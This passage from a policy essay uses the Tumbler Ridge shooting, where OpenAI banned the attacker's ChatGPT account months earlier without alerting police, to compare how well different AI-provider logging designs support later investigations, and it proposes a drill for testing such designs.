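On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then died by suicide, DW reported. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. Automated tools and human investigation had identified the account in June 2025, according to the company's statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

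OpenAI didn't tell the police at the time. About a dozen employees debated whether to, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the account didn't meet its threshold, which The Standard quotes as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

This investigation concerns OpenAI's conduct as much as the attacker's, so "the system" in the table means OpenAI's process for catching misuse. The attacker had a consumer account, so storing the text with the customer would put it on their own devices.

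| Question | Finding | Record behind it | Metadata and flags only | Commitments added | Text with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | OpenAI had identified the account before the attack | flag and ban (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
| Which accounts? | the banned one, and a second found later | account details (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
| When? | June 2025 | date of the flag or ban (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
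| What was asked? | conversations that broke OpenAI's rules | the text (inferred) | no | partly | partly |
| What did the system do? | automated tools and staff identified the account, and OpenAI banned it | flag and staff records (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
| Why? | staff found that it fell short of the threshold | the text and staff's notes (inferred) | partly | partly | partly |
| Who was harmed? | eight people killed, 27 injured | police and medical records (inferred) | yes | yes | yes |
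| Who must be told? | OpenAI decided against telling the police | the text (inferred) | no | no | no |

Metadata and flags alone would preserve most of the outline of the incident, but the dispute is about what they leave out. Survivors and victims' families argue that OpenAI should have called the police. They filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026), which is also suing OpenAI, over copyright. A court can't tell from the label "violence, high" whether a plan looked credible, because novelists and people describing attacks they had suffered would get the same label.

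OpenAI's staff couldn't have applied the threshold in June 2025 without the text either. They would have had to report every account with that label, or none. Commitments wouldn't have changed this, because OpenAI would have had to ask the suspect for the conversations, and the request would have warned someone planning a shooting.

Commitments could have been more useful after the attack. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police were reviewing the contents of electronic devices. If ChatGPT's software had saved the conversations and their random values on those devices, investigators could have used OpenAI's log to check whether any conversations had been altered or were missing. That would have helped the courts and the families, though too late to prevent the attack.

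Missing the second account was a different kind of failure. OpenAI found it only after the police had named the attacker, according to Ground News' summary, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Published reports don't give the matching details, but once OpenAI had the name, ordinary account records were probably enough to find the account. Before that, OpenAI would have needed a link between the two accounts, such as a phone number or a device, and storing more text might not have provided one.

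OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Presumably OpenAI could say this because it still had the conversations, or detailed notes on them, to judge by the new standard. A provider that changes its referral threshold may want to reconsider everyone it banned under the old one, but it can't do that if it has kept only "banned, violence, June 2025".

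The easiest improvement would be to keep a proper record of the decision, including who reviewed the account, which rule they applied, what they concluded and who disagreed. Most of that is about the provider's staff and contains little of the user's text, so the provider could keep it even under strict deletion rules. Investigators could use the record to check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure, but they couldn't tell from a note reading "threshold not met" whether that conclusion was right. There is a strong case for also keeping the flagged conversations when staff have already judged an account dangerous enough to ban.

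### A drill for testing a design

An organisation can find out what its logs are worth before it needs them, by investigating an old case again without the text.

1. Choose a closed case for which the full text still exists. Write down the answers to the eight questions and the record behind each.
2. Make a copy of the records and remove everything the new design would not have kept. Apply its deletion dates too, counting from the day somebody first raised the alarm.
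3. Give the copy to investigators who don't know the case. Mix in several innocent cases that look similar, such as an authorised security test.
4. Let the investigators ask for other records. Colleagues play the victim, the customer and the suspect, and may refuse, stall or hand over an altered file.
5. Count the answers that are right, wrong and missing. Count false accusations separately, because a confident mistake does more harm than a gap.
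6. For each lost answer, look for the smallest extra field that would restore it, and decide whether it is worth its cost in privacy.

Counting only the full "yes" answers in the three tables gives a rough first result.

| Case | Metadata and flags only | Commitments added | Text with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Break-ins during testing | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
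| Tumbler Ridge | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 8 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

These counts come from reading published accounts, not from running the drill, and another reader might score several rows differently. The pattern is probably more reliable than the totals. Storing the text with the customer lets investigators answer five more questions than commitments do, all in the case with an honest customer and none in the cases with spies or a lone attacker.

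A simple count of answers can also mislead. More answers survive for Tumbler Ridge than for any other case, but the two at issue in the lawsuits are lost. The organisers should therefore mark which questions decided the original case before they start, and later report the results for those questions separately.

Providers can't run the drill on ZDR customers' cases, because the text no longer exists. They would have to use their own internal incidents, consumer accounts or artificial cases, which may be easier or harder than ZDR customers' incidents. Closed cases also include only incidents that somebody detected. To test whether an undetected incident would be found, the organisers can hand over several months of stripped records without an alarm and see whether anyone finds it.
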